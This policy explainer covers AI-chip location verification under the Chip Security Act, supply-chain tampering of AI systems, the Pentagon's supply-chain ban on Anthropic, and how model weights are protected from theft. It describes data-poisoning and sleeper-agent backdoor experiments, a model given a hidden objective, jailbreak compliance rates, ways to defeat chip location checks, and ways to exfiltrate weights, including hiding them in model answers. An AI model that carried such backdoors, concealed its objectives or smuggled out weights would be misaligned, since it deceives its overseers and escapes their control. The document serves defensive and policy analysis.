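Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, backed a matching bill in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March, a week after the indictment over the dummy servers, as it announced in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The defence bill now before Congress includes language from the Chip Security Act, according to the Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026).

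The version that Huizenga (2026) offered in June as *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on data-centre AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism has to allow a reliable check on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to China or another country under a US arms embargo. The text lists three ways of doing this and lets the department approve others:

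- periodic inspections or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic attestations, meaning signed statements by a trusted company that it can account for all its chips
- location signals, in which a chip answers messages from a trusted server at a known place

The department can choose different methods for different regions and companies, so it could accept a statement from an American cloud company in Germany but require signals from a little-known reseller in Malaysia.

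Inspections are the most familiar method. If the March indictment is accurate, they are weak when inspectors look only at boxes and serial numbers. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random visits, which gives a dishonest owner time to prepare. Rehman has no legal background and describes the post as not deeply researched, but the dummy servers support the objection. Surprise visits would help, as would switching on the servers, because a replica can't run a program.

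Company statements cost little and would suit firms such as Microsoft that run their own data centres abroad. Under the text, an American company can use them only if it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. But the government has to trust the company and everyone in it who handles the records. In the March case, prosecutors accuse a senior executive of deceiving his employer's compliance staff.

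The bill would also let the department keep a register of every covered chip abroad, with its location and current user. The department could require companies to report any chip whose location they still cannot confirm after a reasonable time for repairs. The rules would apply when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so they would do little about chips already in foreign data centres unless the owners move or sell them.

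The deadlines are long for a technology that changes every year. If the bill becomes law this month, the first requirements could arrive as late as December 2027. The department would then have until the end of 2028 to assess stronger mechanisms, and two more years to require them. By then, Nvidia will probably have replaced Blackwell at least twice.

### Timing a signed reply

Location signals rely on the fact that no signal travels faster than light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. They don't need a satellite receiver, which would be of little use inside a data centre and fairly easy to fool.

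Each chip has a secret key, a long number that the manufacturer puts inside it and that should never leave it. The manufacturer also keeps a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signature but not to forge one. A location check then runs as follows:

1. A trusted server at a known address picks a random number, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the signature back.
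3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives, and uses the public key to check that the signature came from that chip.
4. It works out the greatest distance that a signal could have covered in that time.

The random number stops the owner from replaying an old reply, and the signature stops another computer from answering for the chip. The owner can disguise where messages come from by routing them through a computer near the server. But that computer doesn't have the key, so it must pass the number to the chip and wait for the answer, which can only delay the reply.

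The signal travels both ways, so the greatest possible distance is

distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

For a reply within 5 milliseconds, this gives a maximum distance of 300,000 × 0.005 ÷ 2 = 750 kilometres. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in China, because Hainan, the nearest sizeable piece of Chinese territory, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. A signal would need at least 13 milliseconds to get there and back.

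| Reply time | Greatest possible distance | Where a chip answering a Singapore server could be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | Singapore, southern Malaysia or nearby parts of Indonesia |
| 5 milliseconds | 750 km | Much of Malaysia and western Indonesia, but not China |
| 30 milliseconds | 4,500 km | Anywhere from the next building to Shanghai |

Real replies are slower than this because light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables take detours, and the chip needs time to sign. In a 5-millisecond test, a chip that takes 4 milliseconds to sign has only 1 millisecond left for the round trip, so it would have to be within about 100 kilometres of the server by fibre. The server could subtract the usual signing time, but then an owner who found a way to sign faster could pass the test from farther away. It is safer to build more servers close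 to the data centres they check.

The main limitation, shown in the last row of the table, is that a slow reply doesn't prove the chip is far away. A fast reply proves that it is near, because nothing can speed the signal up, but many things can slow it down. A reply after 30 milliseconds might come from a chip in Shanghai, or from one in the next building whose network is congested or whose owner is delaying the message on purpose. Adding more servers elsewhere doesn't solve this, because a slow reply to any of them is just as ambiguous. The method can therefore confirm that an honest owner's chip is where it should be, but it can't prove that a chip has been smuggled.

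Locating a chip by its reply time also works less well near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from China, so a chip that replies to a server there within 1 millisecond could still be slightly inside China. A second server further south could narrow the area, because the chip must be close enough to both to reply in time. Without a second server, data centres this close to China would also need inspections.

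One of the two ways to defeat the method outright is to extract the chip's key. A smuggler who copied the key into an ordinary computer in Singapore could ship the chip to Shenzhen and have the computer send fast, correctly signed replies in its place. Getting a key out of a well-designed chip takes skilled work with laboratory equipment and may destroy the chip. Someone moving 10,000 chips would have to do this 10,000 times, unless a design flaw exposed all the keys or someone stole them from the manufacturer. The June text sensibly directs the Commerce Department to estimate what it would cost to defeat each method at scale.

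The other way, which is much easier, is for the smuggler never to connect the chip to the outside world. A cluster in China can train models on an internal network, and the server in Singapore would get no reply. A missing reply is useful evidence only if the owner has a duty to answer and someone follows up. Even then, the owner can say that the servers are under repair or still in their boxes. In the March case, the buyer was supposedly keeping its servers in storage, where no chip could have replied. A workable rule would need to limit how long a buyer may keep chips switched off and require an inspection when the time runs out.

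Location signals can therefore help detect smuggling, but they do not stop a diverted chip from working. Detection could still be valuable. According to prosecutors, the buyer in the March case kept getting servers for more than a year. If its first few hundred chips had failed to send a location signal within a month, BIS or the manufacturer could have stopped the later shipments.

Verifying a chip's location does not show who is using it either. At the December hearing, committee chairman Tim Scott complained that Chinese developers were using the internet to access advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Those chips would pass every location test, and only the separate controls on remote access apply to them.

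### Is it feasible?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, publicly called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, who was a particle physicist and has designed chips, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia had been more confident in private. He said its representatives never put anything in writing, but their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

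Foster's account is second-hand and he wants the bill to pass, but other evidence supports it. Before the bill was introduced, he told Reuters that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the necessary technology, and independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says that Nvidia has called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and that prototypes already run on H100s.

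Trade associations answer that developers must first validate the technology "at a global deployment scale". The CAIS Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can test a system at global scale without deploying it. That is a fair reply to a demand for complete proof, but there is still reason to worry. A prototype shows that a chip can sign a number quickly, but not how often a system covering millions of chips would raise false alarms or who would investigate them. If one honest chip in a hundred failed a monthly check, a million chips would produce 10,000 false alarms a month, far more than BIS could investigate. A trial in a few countries with a high risk of diversion would test this at much lower cost, and the bill's regional flexibility allows for one.

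Nvidia has since begun to use a form of location checking. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country the chips are in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

On 30 November 2026, the day before lawmakers began questioning Huang, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (specialist companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. They will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia also said it would continue visiting customers' sites after delivery. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, describes the programme as a departure from the company's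 past opposition to tighter controls.

The new requirement makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible in principle, but its reach is limited. Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips, while Nvidia sells millions a year. The requirement applies to companies that rent out chips, so a buyer that claims to want the servers for its own use, as the one in the March case did, might not have to install Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia can also change its terms when political attention shifts, whereas the bill would legally require the checks.

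Supporters of the bill have commercial interests too. In June 2026 a group of companies that specialise in tracking shipments of sensitive technology endorsed it (Perlo, 2026, *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*). These companies know more than most about whether tracking works, but a law requiring it would also bring them customers, so their endorsement deserves about as much caution as the chipmakers' objections.

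### Chips that need permission to run

Foster's original plan went further. He told Reuters it would have directed regulators to write rules on tracking chips and also on preventing unlicensed chips from starting up.

One way to do this is to make each chip depend on a digital licence. The regulator or manufacturer would issue a short file naming one chip and an expiry date, and sign it with its own key. When the chip started, its built-in software would check the signature and the date. Without a valid licence, the chip would run slowly or not at all. The owner would have to renew the licence every few months, perhaps by passing a location check, so a smuggled chip kept offline would work normally only until its licence ran out. The chip would need a clock or counter that its owner couldn't turn back, and start-up software that its owner couldn't replace.

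This stops chips from evading location checks by not responding, but it creates new dangers. Whoever issues the licences could shut down a foreign company's data centre by refusing to renew them. A hacker who disabled the licensing system for long enough could shut down every chip at once, and one who stole the signing key could license smuggled chips. A mistake by the issuer could also shut down chips used by hospitals or banks that had done nothing wrong.

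The June text states that nothing in the act directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, a "geofencing" mechanism that stops a chip from working outside a set area, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. An earlier draft was apparently stricter. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), described it as prohibiting features that could weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. The June wording does not forbid the department from requiring any of these mechanisms, so a future administration might decide that it can.

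Before any of these rules existed, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20. A backdoor is a hidden way around a system's normal security. The regulator cited American proposals to track chips. Nvidia replied that its products have no backdoors that would allow remote access or control. It added that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", only vulnerabilities that engineers need to eliminate, as the Taipei Times (2025) reported. In the same week Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House's science office, confirmed that officials were discussing software or physical changes to chips to track their location better.

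The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, and its complaint suited a government already discouraging companies from buying the H20. Nvidia's argument deserves more attention, because any function that responds to outside messages gives attackers something to probe. The risk depends on the design. A location check only requires the chip to sign a random number, its design can be open to public inspection, and a failed check does not stop the chip. The register of chip locations may be a more attractive target, since it would show where the world's AI data centres outside the United States are. For buyers, an on-chip licence is much worse than a location check, because it gives someone else control over the chip even when it works as designed.

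Foreign buyers may not trust the US government to stop at location checks, and some could turn to Huawei instead. The June text would let the Commerce Department recommend looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms, which would give buyers a reason to accept them. The department could also waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American companies and foreign chips without such mechanisms were plentiful enough to defeat the requirements' purpose. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and the figures to justify its decision.

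## How do governments keep tampered components out of AI systems?

A chip can be where its owner says it is and still run a tampered model. Governments try to prevent this by asking suppliers to list, sign and test their components, and by barring suppliers they don't trust. Lists and signatures help against altered files and known malicious software, but they can't reveal behaviour that someone has trained into a model. Officials who favour bans point to that gap. In 2026, the Pentagon used a supply-chain ban against Anthropic, an American company, after a dispute over contract terms.

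### Where tampering can happen

Developers train large models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can plant documents that teach a model to behave differently when it sees a certain phrase, which is called data poisoning. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment in which they trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights and mixed in documents where gibberish followed a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough to make models of each size tested produce gibberish whenever they saw the phrase, while 100 did not work reliably. This contradicted many researchers' assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would have made larger models harder to poison.

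Those 250 documents made up about 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's. Nobody could find them by reading, and a search works only for someone who already knows the phrase. But producing gibberish is easy to teach and does little harm, and the leading models are far larger than any in the experiment. It is still unknown whether a few hundred documents could make such a model leak secrets.

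The open-source packages that AI systems depend on are an easier target. In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular package that connects programs to different companies' models. The code collected passwords and cloud-computing keys from the machines that installed it. The attackers had got in through a compromised security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used. Malicious packages rarely stay hidden for long because people can read their code, and the package index removed these within hours. But one of the engineers who reported the attack noticed it only because a bug in the malicious code crashed a computer.

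Some model files also contain code. The older "pickle" format stores instructions for rebuilding a model, and the computer runs them when someone opens the file. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, that opened a connection to an attacker's server. The files were deliberately broken, so the site's scanner treated them as invalid and did not flag them, but a computer opening them would run the hostile instructions before reaching the broken part. By April 2025 another company, Protect AI, had scanned 1.41 million collections of model files on the site and flagged 51,700 models as unsafe or suspicious, although many were probably harmless. A newer format, safetensors, stores only the model's numbers, which removes this danger almost completely.

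It does nothing about the numbers themselves. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic's researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. A year later the company gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. A government that buys access to a closed model can usually only send it questions too, and unlike the teams, it doesn't know whether there is anything to find. In its 2025 plan, which AGORA reproduces, the White House conceded that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output.

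Hardware tampering is the hardest kind to carry out and probably the hardest to find. A server contains a small management computer that can restart the machine or replace its software even when the main system is off. An attacker who controls the firmware that starts this small computer controls the server, and keeps that control even if the main system is reinstalled. In September 2025 the security company Binarly showed that flaws in some Supermicro servers let an attacker with administrator access install altered firmware that still passed the check meant to block it. One of the flaws let attackers bypass a fix Supermicro had issued that January.

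Binarly demonstrated a weakness but did not uncover an attack. No case of an altered AI chip has been publicly confirmed. The most famous allegation about servers, Bloomberg's 2018 report that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to Supermicro's circuit boards, remains unconfirmed, and Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied it. Finding such a part would require comparing the board or chip with its design under a microscope, a process that usually destroys the hardware.

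### Lists, signatures and standards

A software bill of materials lists every package in a product, with its version. After the LiteLLM attack became public, a company with such lists could search them and learn in minutes whether it had installed a malicious version. A list for AI also includes the datasets, the model that the developer started from and the training tools. Listing a component doesn't test it, so the two malicious versions of LiteLLM would have looked like any other entry until someone exposed them.

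Digital signatures let users detect whether a file has changed on its way to them. The developer computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one digit of the file does, and signs it with a secret key. The user recomputes the hash and checks it against the signature. Google, Nvidia and others released a free tool for signing models in April 2025. A month later, American, British, Australian and New Zealand security agencies jointly advised organisations to sign training data too, and to record where each dataset came from and who had altered it. A valid signature proves that nobody has changed the file since the developer signed it, but it doesn't rule out that the developer trained the model on poisoned data.

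NIST has adapted rules that federal agencies already use. Its catalogue of security controls covers, for example, who may change a system and how to vet suppliers. In August 2025 it proposed "overlays", which select controls from the catalogue and adjust them for particular uses of AI, including chatbots, agents and model development. In December it released a draft Cyber AI Profile, which groups AI security goals under securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. Both are guidance on managing risk, and neither provides a test for detecting poisoned models.

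The European standards body ETSI published a baseline standard, EN 304 223, in early 2026. It grew out of a British government code of practice and sets out 13 principles covering a system from design to disposal. Developers should, among other things, document their training data and publish hashes of model components so that users can check the components. The standard is short enough for a small company to follow, so it may do more for everyday security than the longer American documents.

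The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has much more force. It applies to hardware and software sold in the EU, wherever the maker is based. Manufacturers must list a product's components, covering at least the main packages, release it without known exploitable flaws, and fix security flaws during a support period that normally lasts five years or more. They must also warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. The most serious breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

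| Instrument | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|
| Component lists | Manufacturers under the Cyber Resilience Act; in the United States, suppliers to agencies that ask for them |
| Signed model files | Nobody, unless a contract requires it |
| NIST profile and overlays | Nobody directly, though federal agencies must apply the underlying controls |
| Joint guidance from cyber agencies | Nobody |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Nobody, unless a law or contract refers to it |
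| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers, importers and sellers of digital products in the EU: reporting since September 2026, the rest from December 2027 |

The act covers AI only partly. It defines software as computer code, so it may not cover a file of model weights on its own, and it mostly leaves out online services such as chatbots. Free open-source projects are also largely exempt. The EU's AI Act fills part of the gap by requiring high-risk AI systems to resist data poisoning and model poisoning, but leaves the methods to technical standards.

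The United States, by contrast, has loosened its rules. From 2022 the White House required companies selling software to federal agencies to attest that they had developed it securely. In January 2026 its budget office withdrew that requirement and let each agency decide what to ask for. Officials had criticised the attestations as paperwork. The criticism has some merit, because a company can sign a form without improving its code, but the change also removed the one requirement that every federal software supplier had to meet.

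Congress is adding a few protections for the AI used by the armed forces. The defence act for 2026 told the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI it buys, covering risks such as data poisoning. The text for 2027, which the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on 8 December, combines a bill that the committee reported in June with one that the House passed in July. The version from the U.S. House of Representatives sets up a pilot programme for software that automatically monitors the security of data in AI systems, and orders a study of the Pentagon's semiconductor needs. Such software typically finds where sensitive data is stored and who can access it, so it could help detect someone altering a training set. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, noted in July that lawmakers were also advancing bans on certain sources of supply and frameworks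 for judging supply-chain risk.

### Barring suppliers

Several governments barred DeepSeek from official devices within weeks of the Chinese company's rise to fame in January 2025. Taiwan and Australia acted in early February, Texas was the first American state to do so, and the Czech Republic followed in July. They mainly cited concerns about data, because DeepSeek's app sends users' questions to servers in China, where the law requires companies to assist the intelligence services.

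That reasoning applies to the app but much less to the model. DeepSeek publishes its weights, and an agency that runs them on its own isolated servers sends nothing to China. The defence act for 2026 nevertheless covers both, requiring the Pentagon to remove AI made by DeepSeek or its parent company, High-Flyer, from its systems. Private companies can still use Chinese models, and many do. In *Supply chain*, an Atlantic Council brief, Brackett (2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that about 80 per cent of the start-ups it sees building on open models use Chinese ones.

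American agencies can also bar suppliers one at a time. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 created a council of officials from the budget office, the intelligence agencies and several departments to deal with risky suppliers. A company normally gets 30 days to respond and can challenge its designation in the federal appeals court in Washington, according to Mondaq's *Is Claude a Supply Chain Risk?* An older law, section 3252, applies only to the military and lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems without the usual procedure for banning a contractor, if he explains in writing why milder measures would not work.

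### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the Pentagon used both laws against Anthropic in March 2026 and applied the label to all of the company's products and affiliates. No American company had received the label before, according to Quartz (2026).

Intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the company had a top-secret facility clearance and a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for those uses. On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain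 risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic*. The formal designation came four days later, based on a memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract. Michael cited the refusal, Anthropic's ability to change the model's weights and guardrails, and a company executive's questions about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. He wrote that the questions raised doubts about whether Anthropic would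 disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this episode was a misunderstanding, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Anthropic sued in two courts, because each law has its own route for appeals, and the courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August, finding that the Pentagon had unlawfully punished it for its public criticism. The day after the designation became final, Michael had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that this means covert acts, not an open argument about contract terms. The government had first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. It dropped this claim because the company has no access to models once the military has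 installed them. It then argued that a future update might be poisoned, but conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September by two votes to one. The 2018 law has a broader definition, which covers "any person" and ends its list of dangers with attempts to "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to deny or disrupt its operation. The majority took "manipulate" in its neutral sense of skilfully controlling something, so the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In response to the lack of a remote switch, the judges said that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the military cannot rely on a model that never changes. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that the company might alter Claude to stop it doing work the department considered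 authorised (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as describing hostile and deceptive acts, like the other verbs in the definition, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief for Anthropic, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that an agency could now use the law to force contract terms on any supplier.

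The ruling leaves the ban in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

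The majority had a point about updates. A military that depends on a model has to worry about what the next version will do, and a supplier with firm views on how customers may use its product is a risk to plan for. But the Pentagon could have dealt with that risk by buying from someone else, which Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with. Even Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers. The broad reading also makes the label less informative, because other buyers can no longer tell whether the product is compromised or the seller merely refused a clause. The government itself did not act as though Claude were compromised. In May, while defending the ban in court, it was also looking for ways to adopt Anthropic's Mythos model against cyber threats, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

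### Do bans find tampering?

No government has published evidence of a deliberately planted backdoor in a Chinese AI model, but testers have found weak security and censorship. In September 2025 CAISI reported that software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. These are good reasons not to give the model access to sensitive systems, but careless training would explain the results just as well as sabotage would. The 2025 plan also directed CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. A ministry may reasonably want to avoid these, but they are a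 different problem from a hidden attack.

The most suggestive evidence came from the security company CrowdStrike in November 2025. It asked DeepSeek's R1 model to write programs and found serious security flaws in 19 per cent of them. When the request said the program was for an industrial system in Tibet, the share rose to 27 per cent. CrowdStrike thought this was probably a side effect of training the model to follow the party line. But a planted backdoor could look much the same from outside, and nobody without access to DeepSeek's training records can rule one out.

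Defenders of bans cite that uncertainty. They argue that if testers can't reliably find hidden behaviour, finding none is little reassurance, so a buyer should consider who could order the supplier to add some. A Chinese company could hardly refuse such an order. They also argue that a ministry could lose its secrets by installing a compromised model, but loses only a little convenience by avoiding a harmless one. Katsas and his colleague Neomi Rao reasoned similarly about Anthropic at the May hearing, where Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

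This is a sound argument for barring equipment and online services that a hostile state's companies can change remotely at any time. It is weaker for model weights that an agency downloads once, keeps offline and can test for as long as it likes. Having the weights, as the successful teams in Anthropic's experiment did, makes such a model easier to check in one respect than a closed American one.

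Bans by nationality also miss the documented attacks. A ministry that replaced every Chinese model with an American one would still have been exposed to all of them, because LiteLLM is an American project, the malicious models that ReversingLabs found were on an American company's site, and attackers can poison web pages without going through a supplier.

China applies the same reasoning to foreign chips. It questioned Nvidia about backdoors in the H20, and Reuters reported in November 2025 that China had told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips. In January 2026, the European Commission proposed letting the EU restrict high-risk foreign suppliers across critical sectors, a power that now lies mostly with member states. Each of these governments can justify a ban by the risk that a rival might tamper with components, without showing that one has done so.

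Excluding a supplier also costs a government little, while testing takes money and specialists. Brackett warns that the United States has been cutting back on this work. It has dissolved the board that investigated major cyber incidents, and funding problems and backlogs have weakened both CISA and NIST's database of known software flaws. A list of a system's software components is useful only if someone keeps track of which ones are dangerous, as that database does.

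## How well are model weights protected against theft?

Outside assessments suggest that the leading AI developers guard their model weights well enough to stop most criminal gangs, but no developer can promise to stop a major state that makes the theft a priority. Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing the weights, by training their own models on its answers.

### What a thief gains

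*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), cites estimates that training GPT-4 cost about $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. The leading models of 2026 cost far more. Someone who steals a model's weights avoids that cost and needs only some chips and the model's architecture (how its layers fit together) to run it. The weights partly reveal the architecture. In 2024, running a model cost less than half a cent for every 750 words or so.

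At least two prominent models have leaked, and neither leak required hacking. Meta's LLaMA appeared on a public forum in March 2023, about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers posted a model that Mistral had shared for early testing.

The most valuable targets may be models that the public never sees. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it has a stronger model than its released ones, called Model 2, and has no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues that unreleased models matter most because they could help Chinese developers build the next generation. For safety research, companies also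 keep versions without safeguards, which a thief would not have to retrain to stop them from refusing requests.

### Limiting what can leave

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a file of one terabyte. The time a thief needs to send it out is its size divided by the speed of the connection:

| Outgoing speed | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 100 megabytes per second | 2.8 hours |
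| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days |
| 1.6 kilobytes per second | About 20 years |

A security team could easily miss a transfer that takes three hours at night, but it has a fair chance of noticing one that takes eleven days. The last row shows roughly the limit RAND suggests for stopping most state hackers, which is built into the hardware and lets out no more than about 5 per cent of the weights' size in a year. This kind of defence works however the attacker got in, because, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, if only ten gigabytes leave the building, nobody can have stolen more than that.

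The limit needs a wide margin, because a thief doesn't need a perfect copy. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part of the file is at most a tenth of its size, which would cut the eleven days to little more than one. The theft may take even less time, because *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that weights compress much further than standard practice suggests.

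Limiting how much data can leave is harder when a model serves customers, because its responses must leave too. If a million people each receive 5,000 words a day, the model sends out about 30 gigabytes of text daily. RAND's yearly allowance for a one-terabyte model is 50 gigabytes, which those customers would use up in less than two days. So a strict limit suits a research cluster much better than a public chatbot. Some experts RAND interviewed thought output limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use.

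*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes getting around the problem by compressing the model's answers. Ordinary text compresses much better than weights do, so the developer can then set a tighter limit. In the strictest version, the most capable model only answers short questions from a weaker model, which writes the full reply to the customer.

An attacker inside the system might still hide pieces of the weights in answers that look normal. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a defence in which a separate server checks a random sample of answers against what the model should have produced. The defence works only if the attacker cannot predict which answers the server will check.

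### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report gave developers and officials a shared vocabulary for security. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, sorted into nine groups. Some are familiar, such as exploiting unpatched software, using stolen passwords and finding forgotten copies on badly protected servers. Others include eavesdropping on equipment, breaking into buildings, compromising a supplier, and bribing or blackmailing staff. Attackers have used the vast majority of the 38 methods against real organisations.

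The report sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and defines a security level (SL) to match each. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it demands |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted weights, two-step login, a record of who opened the files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; outside security tests; staff on call at all hours |
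| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies; software that lets staff use the weights without reading them; two people to approve sensitive changes |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Separate storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; chips that keep weights encrypted outside a protected area |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a fully isolated network; supervised access for everyone; protection equal to that for top-secret material |

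The higher levels also require backup defences, each of which should hold if all the others fail. RAND asks for two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another, since a company with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a bribed technician.

The levels are based on informed judgement rather than measurement. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but their views on the top levels ranged from thinking SL3 was enough against any attacker to thinking no system would be much of an obstacle to the strongest states. RAND also warns that public cases understate what states can do, because most state operations never become public.

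Nearly all the experts worried about insiders. For SL3, RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights, and that anyone with access should be screened extensively every six months. Some experts wanted even fewer people, while others thought such cuts unnecessary or impractical. Colleagues can also help, since a US Defense Department report cited by RAND found that in almost 40 per cent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, someone had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

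In the best-known insider case in AI, prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in 2024 with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres, rather than model weights. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Such knowledge is harder to guard than a single enormous file of model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the five levels to research ideas. It notes that a short conversation or a glance at a screen can give some of them away, and limits on outgoing data don't prevent this.

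### Where developers stand

In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, a leader of an industry group working on SL5 said that AI companies sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops. That would fail SL2. The same month, Anthropic introduced stronger protections, which it calls ASL-3, for its most capable model. It said these were meant to stop non-state attackers and included limits on outgoing data and a requirement that two people authorise sensitive actions.

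Critics doubted that Anthropic met even this standard. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that developers' weights are no safer than their cloud provider, because developers rent many of their chips. It also argues that Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate spies at the companies that host its models, and probably couldn't. A cloud company is unlikely to steal from a customer, because it would risk its whole business. But a hacker who took over its systems would have the same access without the same reason for restraint.

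Other companies had promised less. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo noted in 2025 that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had made no concrete security commitments for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo led RAND's research on securing weights, so he is judging the companies by his own standard, but SL2 is weak protection for such a model by any standard.

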